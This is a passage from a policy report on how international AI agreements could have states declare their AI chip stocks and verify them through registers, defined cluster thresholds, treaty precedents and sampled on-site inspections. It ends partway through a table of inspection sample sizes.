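# Declaring AI chip stocks and verifiably destroying older chips under AI agreements

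## Why an AI agreement would count chips

Several proposals for international AI agreements would have states declare how many AI chips they hold and where, let other parties check the declaration, and destroy or retire some of the chips under supervision. The aim is to limit how powerful an AI system anyone can train, or at least to know who could train a powerful one. No such agreement was in force in late 2026, so the evidence comes from the proposals, data on chip production and ownership, and older treaties under which inspectors counted and destroyed missiles, tanks and chemical weapons.

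An AI agreement would count chips because they are the easiest part of AI development to count. The hardware that trains large models is expensive, bulky and comes from a handful of factories, while software costs almost nothing to copy and people take research ideas with them when they move.

### Chips, H100-equivalents and FLOP

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions at once, since training and running AI models consists mostly of these operations. The usual reference chip is the H100, made by the American company Nvidia. An H100-equivalent expresses any chip's computing power as a multiple of one H100, so a stock of chips from several makers can be counted as a single number. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis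 and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California.

The unit is rough. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its arithmetic. A November 2026 US rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, which is about 750 H100 or H200 chips according to TechCrunch, as cited in UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*. The H200, a later Nvidia chip, has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but nearly twice the memory. TPP counts the two chips the same, even though memory matters a great deal for running a large model.

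The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one chip at full speed would need about 127 years for that run. Chips do not reach full speed in real training. If they average half speed, finishing in 90 days takes about 1,000 chips, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 26,000 in the same time. (Training at 8-bit precision would roughly halve both counts.) A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the chips must constantly exchange partial results over fast connections. Developers therefore normally put them in one building, or in a few buildings close together.

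The same arithmetic shows why an agreement can leave small numbers of chips unmonitored, and the limits of doing so. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and prohibit concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s at half speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so they are a poor way to break the ban. But they would reach 10²² in about two weeks, so a group with two ordinary eight-H100 servers could do a run that needs approval while staying within the 16-chip limit for unmonitored sites.

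### Monitoring needs an address

Almost every method of checking what a chip is doing requires access to the chip or its building. Inspectors can visit the building and install tamper-proof cameras. Instruments can measure power draw and network traffic, and a verifier can rerun part of the work an operator claims to have done and compare the results. Verifiers cannot use these methods on chips in a building that nobody has listed.

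Many frontier AI chips have no publicly known location. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware, had identified facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch looked only for large sites and worked from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with intelligence services and legal powers should do much better. Still, 15% is a low starting point for anyone trying to list the chips from outside.

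Some chips could help regulators locate them. *Tracking AI Chips*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats location verification as a leading proposal for enforcing US export controls against smuggling. The method seems better suited to export controls than to a treaty. A company that wants to keep buying chips has a reason to keep the feature working, but a state hiding chips from its treaty partners has a strong reason to disable it or leave those chips unplugged until it needs them.

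Koopmanschap and Barten, who work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, divide the policing of a hardware agreement into three problems, following a grouping in the MIRI draft:

- keeping monitored chips from misuse;
- bringing newly made chips under control;
- finding the chips that already exist.

They are fairly optimistic about preventing misuse of monitored chips, because someone can cut the power to the whole facility as a last resort. They are also optimistic about controlling new chips, because so few companies supply them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The parties could therefore track every chip from the factory or, in the worst case, halt production.

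They expect an agreement to fail first at finding existing chips, since this gets harder as the number of chips that matters gets smaller. If hidden sites stay hidden, they write, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Most existing chips would come under control through the declarations that states make on joining, and searches would have to find any chips the declarations left out.

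If the parties control new production, the stock of unmonitored chips stops growing on the day the agreement starts, so they can account for most of those chips with one good count. But a chip missed in that count may go undetected until it breaks or someone reports it.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge that monitoring can prevent misuse, but they exclude "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security" from that judgement. They add that external instruments might cover such chips, but that it is an open question whether the instruments cover every case. They assess only technical feasibility, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty, as well as how the United States and China would each verify the other's enforcement at home.

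In this report, a legacy chip is an AI chip made before an agreement and without built-in means of checking or limiting its use. Most chips now in service probably fit this definition. The remaining options for them are crude: keep inspectors on site, switch the chips off and verify that they stay off, lock them in storage, or destroy them.

### Correct and complete

A traveller tells a customs officer that she has two bottles of wine in her suitcase. The officer opens it and finds two bottles. The declaration is correct, but to find out whether it is complete, the officer would also have to search her coat, her other bag and her husband's luggage.

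Nuclear inspectors also use the terms correctness and completeness. For chips, correctness means that the 50,000 chips a state declared at a given site are there and are of the declared type. Completeness means that the state has no undeclared site. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the declared sites. To test completeness, they need an independent estimate of how many chips the state should have, or a way to search places the state did not declare.

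A gap between a state's declared and actual stock of chips matters more once destruction begins. Suppose a state holds a million chips, declares 950,000 and hides 50,000. The hidden chips are 5% of its stock, which might not change the balance with a rival that holds a similar number. If the state then verifiably destroys 800,000 declared chips, the hidden chips become a quarter of its remaining stock. An undercount that the parties could accept at first may be unacceptable after a deep cut, so the case for destroying chips depends on how complete the count was.

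### Who has proposed what

Yonadav Shavit set out much of the basic scheme in March 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Verifiers would track chips from the factory, and developers would have to prove what training they had run on them. In April 2023, Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI treaty would pose the kinds of difficulties that nuclear arms control had already managed. In August 2024, *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Akash Wasil and colleagues, surveyed the available methods, including chip factory inspections, financial intelligence and whistleblower protections.

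Most of the detailed work dates from 2025. In June, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart listed about a hundred measures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In July, Baker and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford published *Verification for International AI Governance*. All three papers cover methods and leave open what an agreement should forbid.

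Other proposals started from the prohibition. *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues) all proposed ceilings on training in 2025. The MIRI draft, a full treaty text, followed in November. It would put the United States and China at the head of a coalition and gather existing chips into monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues think it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but say the political will does not exist.

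Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals, all but the two from 2023. Seven include a register of chip locations. The plan from Al Ramiah and colleagues does not, but it does track chip production. Most other measures appear in fewer proposals. Six track production, and only three provide for inspections inside chip factories. The seven proposals with registers are not entirely independent, because Aaron Scher is the lead author of two of them. Their registers may also differ considerably, because the comparison records only whether a proposal contains at least one measure of a given kind.

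Only the MIRI draft would consolidate chips into monitored sites, and none of the comparison's three tables has a row for destroying chips. The nearest entries are for kill-switches, included in four proposals, which disable a chip without removing it. In the text, Koopmanschap and Barten say that hidden capacity, once found, would be monitored or "dismantled", but they do not describe how. Some of the eight proposals may still discuss destruction, but its absence from the tables suggests that it has so far been a side issue in this literature, well behind registers, inspections and on-chip controls.

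The proposals that set ceilings differ enormously in what a state would have to list.

| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Computing power at which licensing or monitoring starts | Location register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | no |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, about 100 H100s | yes |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP a second, about 1,000 H100s | yes |
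| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100s | yes |

The conversions into H100s assume 10¹⁵ operations a second for each chip. A register based on Aguirre's figure could concentrate on large data centres, while one based on the MIRI figure would also have to cover university departments, hospitals and small companies with three servers. There will probably be pressure to lower these limits, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same FLOP. If they were lowered, a register designed for large sites would have to add smaller ones, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents are the hardest to find from outside.

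### The diplomatic position in late 2026

Such an agreement would depend on the United States and China, which already talk about AI. During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Progress has been slow. VOA (2026), the American state broadcaster, reported on 16 November that the emergency mechanism was not yet operational and that contacts still ran mostly through senior officials. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, but no account of its results had surfaced by early December.

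Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also said that he and Xi would create some joint safety mechanisms, according to *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, from Poland's TVN24, but he mentioned nothing like a count of chips.

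Chips came up only as a trade dispute. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department issued a rule tightening control over AI chip sales to third-party data centres abroad (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule is partly meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power they are not allowed to buy. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The rule's 12-million-TPP line shows that a government can write a workable legal threshold in units of computing power. The rule also gives the US government information about chips in other countries without obliging it to declare its own.

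The dispute makes a future count harder in at least two ways. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. Owners of smuggled chips have a strong motive to keep them out of any register. According to the same article, Alibaba is training its next flagship model on in-house chips and DeepSeek is reportedly turning to Huawei's. As Chinese developers move to Chinese hardware, American sales records will cover a shrinking share of the chips China holds.

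Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. In mid-November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains that commits them to act together against theft and smuggling. But China is not a party, and the declaration reportedly does not cover disclosure of chip stocks.

Judging by the lack of news reports, no government appears to have publicly offered to declare its AI chips, though officials may have discussed it in private. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the issues left over from Shenzhen were a set of import duty cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

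## Writing the declaration

Article V of the MIRI draft puts a declaration of chips into treaty language, so it shows what a drafter has to decide. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days after the agreement took effect to find every covered chip cluster within its jurisdiction, gather the clusters into declared facilities, and send a register of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would coordinate inspections. A covered chip cluster is a set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity. For the chips in these clusters, the register must give:

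- location;
- type;
- quantity;
- serial numbers or other unique identifiers, where available;
- interconnects, the links that let the chips work together.

The state must send an updated register at least every 90 days. It must also give at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, within the country or across a border, and wait for the Technical Body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. In a safety or security emergency, the state can move the chips first and report as soon as practicable. Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the Technical Body certifies their destruction.

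Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, sketched a different set of duties in an appendix. He meant it to show that states could verify a count of chips mostly with methods nuclear inspectors had already used, not as a policy proposal. Each state would notify an international organisation of the locations, technical specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips and of the machines that make them. Data-centre chips would be allowed only in production facilities, data centres, storage facilities or elimination facilities (where operators destroy them), or in transit between these for a limited time.

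Article V lets an individual keep a single H100, because one chip is not a cluster. Baker's rule would prohibit this unless the chip's location had been declared as a data centre. His rule is simpler to inspect, since a single H100 in an undeclared warehouse is a violation and inspectors don't have to count the other chips there. But every university department with one server would have to declare a site or give up the server. Baker accepts that individuals might need separate rules for ordinary commercial chips, and he leaves open exactly which chips his scheme would cover.

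### Which chips count

Scher and colleagues define an AI chip as an integrated circuit designed primarily for AI computations, though the term may also include other hardware that people can repurpose. They leave the precise wording to an annex. They see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they count any group of chips whose total capacity exceeds the limit and that someone could configure for AI.

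Defining covered clusters by capacity avoids arguments about what a chip is for, but it can also include gaming hardware. Under the draft, a group of chips is a covered cluster if it exceeds a limit on either arithmetic capacity or memory. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, has 24 gigabytes, so a gaming café with 54 of them would exceed the limit. An annex could exempt gaming cards, but people also train AI models on them.

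Export regulators have mostly set limits per chip instead. The US rule of October 2023 set its main limit at a TPP of 4,800, just below the 4,992 of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020. A customs officer can apply such a limit by looking up the model number on a list. But manufacturers design chips to fall below it, as Nvidia did with the H20 for the Chinese market. A treaty would probably need a list of known models, plus a numerical limit for models not yet listed.

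### Why the line is at 16

The figure of 16 follows mainly from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues estimate that a group of that size could do a run that needs approval in 7.3 days but would take two years to do a forbidden one, assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

The line protects another of the draft's limits much less well. For models that existed before the agreement, the draft bans further training above 10²³ FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 16 H100s would reach that limit in 73 days. Someone who downloaded a strong open model before the agreement could therefore break the limit soon afterwards, using only unregistered chips. The explanation for the figure of 16 does not cover this case.

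They also wanted a threshold that ordinary people would not cross by accident, and few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of chips. They also had to consider how hard small groups of chips are to find. They expect that data centres with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably still fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 may become quite difficult. They call the 16-chip threshold "likely to be challenging" and say they chose it partly because lower ones would be even less feasible, but they also say it might have to drop to 8.

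A drafter also has to define when chips count as a group. In the draft, chips form a group if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they are networked to work on one job. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster, even if three different companies own them. The 25-gigabit threshold is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so the rule should not affect home users. The memory limit is meant to stop people from spreading a forbidden run over many small groups.

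The US export rule of November 2026 faces the same problem. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold of 12 million TPP applies to a single site or to "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unit. A treaty could start from that definition.

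Wherever the registration threshold is set, the register will not cover a state's whole stock. If 1,000 companies each own two eight-chip H100 servers, together they hold 16,000 H100s, all lawfully unregistered. Scher and colleagues ask states only for "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and spot new clusters. They considered making owners register every chip above one H100-equivalent, but decided against it because they do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for. That may be right, but it is a guess. Anyone who compares the register with production figures will need to allow for chips held by small owners.

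### Adding up different chips

The draft measures H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed, with one equal to 989 trillion operations a second (TFLOP/s) at 16-bit precision, or a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues choose speed because they think it matters more for AI training than memory or anything else. But a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory, and the rate at which it can do this, its memory bandwidth, often limits how fast it can run a large model to answer users. A drafter concerned mostly with how many AI systems a state could run would have a good case for counting memory bandwidth.

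Suppose a state holds 100,000 chips of four types, including Huawei's Ascend 910B, a widely used Chinese chip. The figures below are rounded from the makers' specifications for the usual server versions. The 910B figures are the most often quoted ones, but Huawei has also sold slower versions.

| Chip | Number held | Arithmetic rate, TFLOP/s | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | H100-equivalents by bandwidth |
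|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 40,000 | 312 | 12,600 | 2.0 | 23,900 |
| H100 | 30,000 | 989 | 30,000 | 3.35 | 30,000 |
| H200 | 10,000 | 989 | 10,000 | 4.8 | 14,300 |
| Ascend 910B | 20,000 | 400 | 8,100 | 1.6 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100,000 | | 60,700 | | 77,800 |

The same fleet is 28% larger when measured by bandwidth. If the parties used memory capacity (80 gigabytes for the A100 and H100, 141 for the H200 and 64 for the 910B), the total would be about 103,600, which is 71% more than the total measured by arithmetic performance.

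The choice of measure would matter in a negotiation. The A100s are 21% of this fleet by arithmetic and 31% by bandwidth. If the treaty capped what each state may hold, a state with many old chips would argue for arithmetic, which makes its stock look smaller. If the treaty gave credit for chips destroyed, the same state would prefer bandwidth. The gap is wider for the H20, which equals about 0.15 of an H100 by arithmetic and 1.2 by bandwidth, so two accountants could honestly report totals for the same H20s that differ eightfold.

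The choice of measure also changes how many chips make a covered cluster. Exceeding 16 H100-equivalents takes 51 A100s by arithmetic speed, but only 17 A100s or ten H200s by memory capacity. If memory capacity is used, two eight-chip H200 servers go on the register, while two eight-chip H100 servers, which do arithmetic just as fast, do not.

Regulators already use both kinds of measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US export rule from January, moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

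A treaty need not permanently settle which unit to use for total computing power if the register lists chips by type and quantity, as Article V requires. Anyone can then recalculate the total in a different unit. If a state declared only "60,700 H100-equivalents", its partners could not convert the total or check it against the chips they could see.

### What to list for each chip

The declaration has to give each chip's exact type. Nvidia has sold the H100 both as a server module and as a plug-in card, and the card does about a quarter less arithmetic per second than the module and has 40% less memory bandwidth. An entry that lists only "H100" is too vague to convert.

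The declaration lists interconnects because they affect what the chips can do together. A thousand H100s in separate servers on an office network would be very slow at training one large model, though they could still run many copies of a smaller one. An operator can buy faster interconnects later, so this entry may go out of date sooner than the others.

Article V says little about how precise a declared location must be. Baker suggests that operators could also declare what each room in a data centre is for, so that inspectors would know to ask about a server in a room declared as an office. Serial numbers let inspectors pick chips from the list and ask to see them, and let the parties track a chip between sites.

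Article V does not require the register to name the chips' owners or users. The draft leaves chip use to separate monitoring, but ownership matters for deciding who has to declare the chips.

### Chips that one country's firm owns in another

If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia with 20,000 H100s and rents it to a Chinese company, Article V puts the duty on the state with jurisdiction over the cluster, which would normally be Malaysia. Baker's scheme also goes by territory. The United States already takes a broader view of its jurisdiction, since its export law applies to American chips after they leave the country.

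The November 2026 rule is based on ownership. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide large amounts of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another listed country. In the Malaysian example, the relevant company would be the Chinese tenant.

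Territory seems a better basis for treaty declarations than ownership, because the host state can send police into the building and cut the power, and the owner's home state cannot. However, a company from a member state could put a large cluster in a country outside the agreement, where nobody would have to declare it. A drafter could close this gap by requiring each state to also list clusters that its companies own abroad. Some chips would then be declared twice, but their serial numbers would identify the duplicates.

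Companies own most of the chips, so a state would need a domestic law to make them report their stocks. Scher and colleagues point to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the United States applied to its own companies by passing an act in 1998.

### Military sites

Article V applies to all covered clusters, with no exception for armed forces. It also suggests that inspectors should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any cluster within 12 hours, which would rule out clusters at some remote bases.

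Governments will probably ask to exempt chips for military use. Nuclear safeguards allow a state without nuclear weapons to withdraw material from inspection for a military use other than explosives, such as submarine reactors. A similar exemption for chips would be very hard to contain, because an H100 that processes radar images one week can train a language model the next. A state could lawfully keep its most important clusters at exempt sites.

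The objection that locations must stay secret is easier to manage. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear arms, came with a classified agreement in which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams. Baker argues that if the United States and the Soviet Union could tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, states could do the same for data centres. I think this holds for location, but the precedent is weaker support for disclosing what is inside, because counting missiles reveals little about them and a military data centre contains many secrets.

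A register also gives other states a list of targets. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because those states could disable consolidated chips if their owner broke the agreement, but a defence ministry may regard it as a disadvantage.

### How often to update it

A thousand H100s running at half speed with 16-bit arithmetic reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 23 days. If the register is updated every 90 days, a state could take a thousand chips off a declared site, finish a forbidden run and put them back before the next update. The 14 days' notice of transfers therefore matters more than the interval between updates, but it works only if inspectors or cameras can tell when chips leave without notice.

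The draft notice requirement applies to "any planned transfer of AI chips". Read literally, this would make a shop wait two weeks for approval before selling one chip to a student, although the student could lawfully keep it unmonitored. A final text would presumably limit the rule to clusters or to shipments above some size.

Baker also suggests borrowing a rule from nuclear inspectors that would require a site to keep any chips it receives for a minimum period before shipping them on. Otherwise, an operator could always tell inspectors that it had just shipped the chips they wanted to see.

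The first 120 days also raise a problem of timing. Scher and colleagues think states could locate large data centres within days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters might take longer because the receiving sites may need more capacity. They consider staging the declarations, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents declared within 10 days and those above 10,000 within the next 30. Inspectors would learn about the biggest sites first, but owners of small clusters would have longer to hide them.

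### How states declared missiles and tanks

In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. An accompanying Memorandum of Understanding listed the number of missiles and launchers of each type at each site, the site's coordinates, and the length, diameter and weight of each type of missile. The Soviet Union declared 826 intermediate-range missiles and the United States 689, in addition to shorter-range missiles. The parties updated the data every six months. The United States declared the missiles it had based in Western Europe, and the host countries agreed to let Soviet inspectors in.

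The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited the conventional forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact between the Atlantic and the Urals. It covered battle tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Each December the parties exchanged figures for the start of the new year, listing equipment by type, military unit and location. They also had to report when a unit's holdings changed by 10% or more.

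| Declaration | What it covers | What it lists | Regular update |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Memorandum | all missiles and launchers of named types | site coordinates, counts and dimensions by type | every six months |
| CFE exchange | five categories of equipment | location, unit and counts by type | every year |
| Scher and colleagues | AI chips in clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | location, type, quantity, serial numbers, interconnects | every 90 days |
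| Baker | cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them | location, specifications, unique identifiers | regular, no interval given |

Both treaties left some equipment out (the Soviet Union had moved thousands of tanks east of the Urals before signing the CFE Treaty), but the items they covered were fairly easy to define. The CFE Treaty defines a battle tank as weighing at least 16.5 tonnes and having a gun of at least 75 millimetres that turns through a full circle, which an inspector can check with a tape measure and a weighbridge. The INF Treaty was even simpler because it banned whole types of missile, so it didn't need to limit the number at each site. Armies owned nearly all of these weapons, and new types appeared slowly.

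Chips differ on every one of these points. Companies own most of them, there are millions, and Nvidia brings out a new generation about once a year. Under the MIRI draft, whether a chip has to be declared also depends on what other chips are near it, which is not the case for tanks. For example, eight H100s become declarable when someone installs another nine in the same building.

Armies build ambulances and command vehicles on the same chassis as troop carriers, so the parties to the CFE Treaty listed these "look-alikes" by model and let inspectors look inside. A chip agreement would face a similar problem, because Nvidia has sold the same chip as a gaming card, the RTX 4090, and as a data-centre card, the L40. A list of models could work for chips too, if the parties revised it often enough.

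### Records a state could start from

The nearest thing to a chip register in US law was a requirement that approved foreign data centres, known as Data Center Validated End Users, keep inventory logs and report twice a year, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). That paper predates the November rule, which ended the programme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The inventory duty, which a treaty drafter might have wanted to copy, has therefore probably lapsed.

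The remaining records are mostly of sales. Avellar and Grunewald note that export licences and shipping declarations give quantities and buyers, but that they show cumulative shipments rather than what is on a site today. Ordinary US record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Chips also pass through distributors to many small resellers, so the first buyer on file is often not the current owner.

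The November rule adds some information. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered recipients if reports are filed. Katten says the recipients must report monthly, while Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter or whoever transfers the chips. Exporters must also keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those records would help show who rents the chips, which Article V does not require anyone to declare.

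Exporters selling to China under the January rule must show that the total TPP they export will not exceed half of what they ship to American customers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. So some companies already have to total their sales in a common unit of computing power. Malaysia plans to go further by making data centres disclose their imports of AI chips and their power use, its trade minister said in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If that includes existing sites, Malaysia could have a better start on a register than most countries.

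These US rules concern exports, so they don't cover chips that stay in the United States. The most useful records of those chips are probably the ones data-centre operators keep for their own purposes, such as databases of the equipment in each rack. A large cloud company could likely turn its database into a register within weeks. The 120 days would be tighter for the company with three servers, which may have only an invoice.

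## Counting the declared chips on site

Once the parties have exchanged registers, inspectors must check whether the listed chips exist and are of the declared type. The first round of visits is the baseline inspection, and every later check builds on its result. Nobody has yet carried out a baseline inspection of AI chips under a treaty. The closest models are the missile inspections of 1988 and the visits US export officers make to check whether chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

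### How inspectors counted missiles in 1988

The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988 and gave both sides 90 days to finish their baseline inspections. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 items at 130 sites, including 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the official history. The United States declared 2,332 items at 31 sites. Inspectors visited all 161 sites between 1 July and 29 August.

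The Americans trained 20 teams of at most ten people each, including linguists and missile specialists. Sixteen hours before a team landed in Moscow, Washington told the Soviets when it would arrive and who was on it, but not which site it would inspect. After landing, the team had to wait at least four hours before naming the site, and the Soviets then had nine hours to get it there. Soviet escorts stayed with the inspectors throughout. At the base, the inspectors counted the missiles and compared them with the declared numbers and types. A brochure from the On-Site Inspection Agency, which ran the American side, shows the scales, measuring tapes, rod and camera they used.

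The average Soviet site had 42 declared items, so a team could look at all of them. Even so, the work strained the agency's staff. At times fewer than 15 of the 120 were in Washington, according to the copy of the history at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

One data centre with 10,000 chips would hold more declared items than the two superpowers listed in total. Chips are also much easier to move than missiles. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so with nine hours' warning an operator could truck in servers from another site to replace missing ones. A chip treaty would probably need to freeze transfers between sites until the baseline was finished. The 14 days' notice in the MIRI draft would help, because inspectors could treat any unannounced delivery as a violation.

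### A visit to a data centre

Suppose a state has declared a site with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection procedure for exported chips, most of which would carry over to a treaty. Before the visit, the operator sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will meet the inspectors. The inspectors check that these documents agree and that the building could house the chips. Running all 1,250 servers at full load takes nearly 13 megawatts before cooling, which a building with a 5-megawatt grid connection could not supply.

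On arrival, the inspectors take up positions at the exits. Baker suggests in Appendix G of his paper that they examine anything leaving a room they have not yet reached, so that staff cannot move chips ahead of them. He also borrows a nuclear inspection practice called design information verification, in which inspectors compare the building with its declared plans to look for secret rooms.

The inspectors pick serial numbers at random from the register only at this point. If the operator knew the numbers a day earlier, it could make sure those chips were in place. Both sides could contribute to the random draw, so the host knows nobody is steering it towards a sensitive server.

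Staff lead the inspectors to each chosen chip. The inspectors read its serial number, look for signs that someone has moved the label, and test whether the chip works. The strongest test is attestation, in which the chip answers a challenge using a secret key unique to it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number and confirming them by attestation, because people can forge labels. Older chips may lack such a key, so inspectors could instead have them run a calculation that only a chip of the declared type would finish in the time allowed.

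Starting from the register in this way finds missing chips but not undeclared ones. Baker therefore adds "undeclared item inspections". Inspectors count the chips in the server rooms, read the identifiers of some of them and check that these are on the register. They also search offices and storerooms, using equipment that can detect chips. For chips with built-in security features, Baker would have inspectors test a random sample for tampering.

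Before leaving, the inspectors can put tamper-evident seals on the servers and install cameras, so that a later team can check a seal instead of testing the chips again. Nuclear inspectors verified about 25,000 seals a year in 2019 and 2020, according to Baker. But data centre operators have to open servers for repairs. A study cited by Avellar and Grunewald found that operators replaced about 0.45% of A100 and H100 chips a year. At that rate, the operator of a site with 10,000 chips would break a seal almost every week, and someone would have to witness the repair or check it afterwards.

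The inspectors finish by writing a report that lists the serial numbers they checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations, supported by time-stamped photographs. It would help if both team leaders signed it on the spot, as INF team leaders did, because disputes are easier to settle while the chips are still there to check.

### How many chips to check

Testing all 10,000 chips would take weeks, so inspectors would test a sample. Suppose 100 of the chips (1%) are missing or fake. A single random check has a 99% chance of landing on a good chip, so the chance that *n* checks all land on good chips is 0.99ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip, this has to fall to 5%:

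0.99ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298

About 300 checks are therefore enough. This calculation assumes inspectors could draw the same chip twice, which makes almost no difference when the sample is a small share of the chips on site.

If only ten chips are bad, the same formula gives about 3,000 checks. That is too many, because inspectors who never check a chip twice are steadily shrinking the pool in which the bad ones can hide. After *n* checks, each bad chip has a chance of about 1 − *n*/10,000 of still being among the unchecked ones. The chance that all ten have escaped is roughly that number to the tenth power:

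(1 − *n*/10,000)¹⁰ = 0.05, so 1 − *n*/10,000 ≈ 0.741 and *n* ≈ 2,600

Inspectors would have to examine about a quarter of the site to have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad chip if the shortfall were 0.1%. The other figures below use the same method and the same 95% chance.

| Chips missing or fake | Checks at a site with 10,000 chips | Checks at a site with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 300 |
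| 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 17 | 1,600 | 16,200 |
| 10 | 2,600 | 25,900 |

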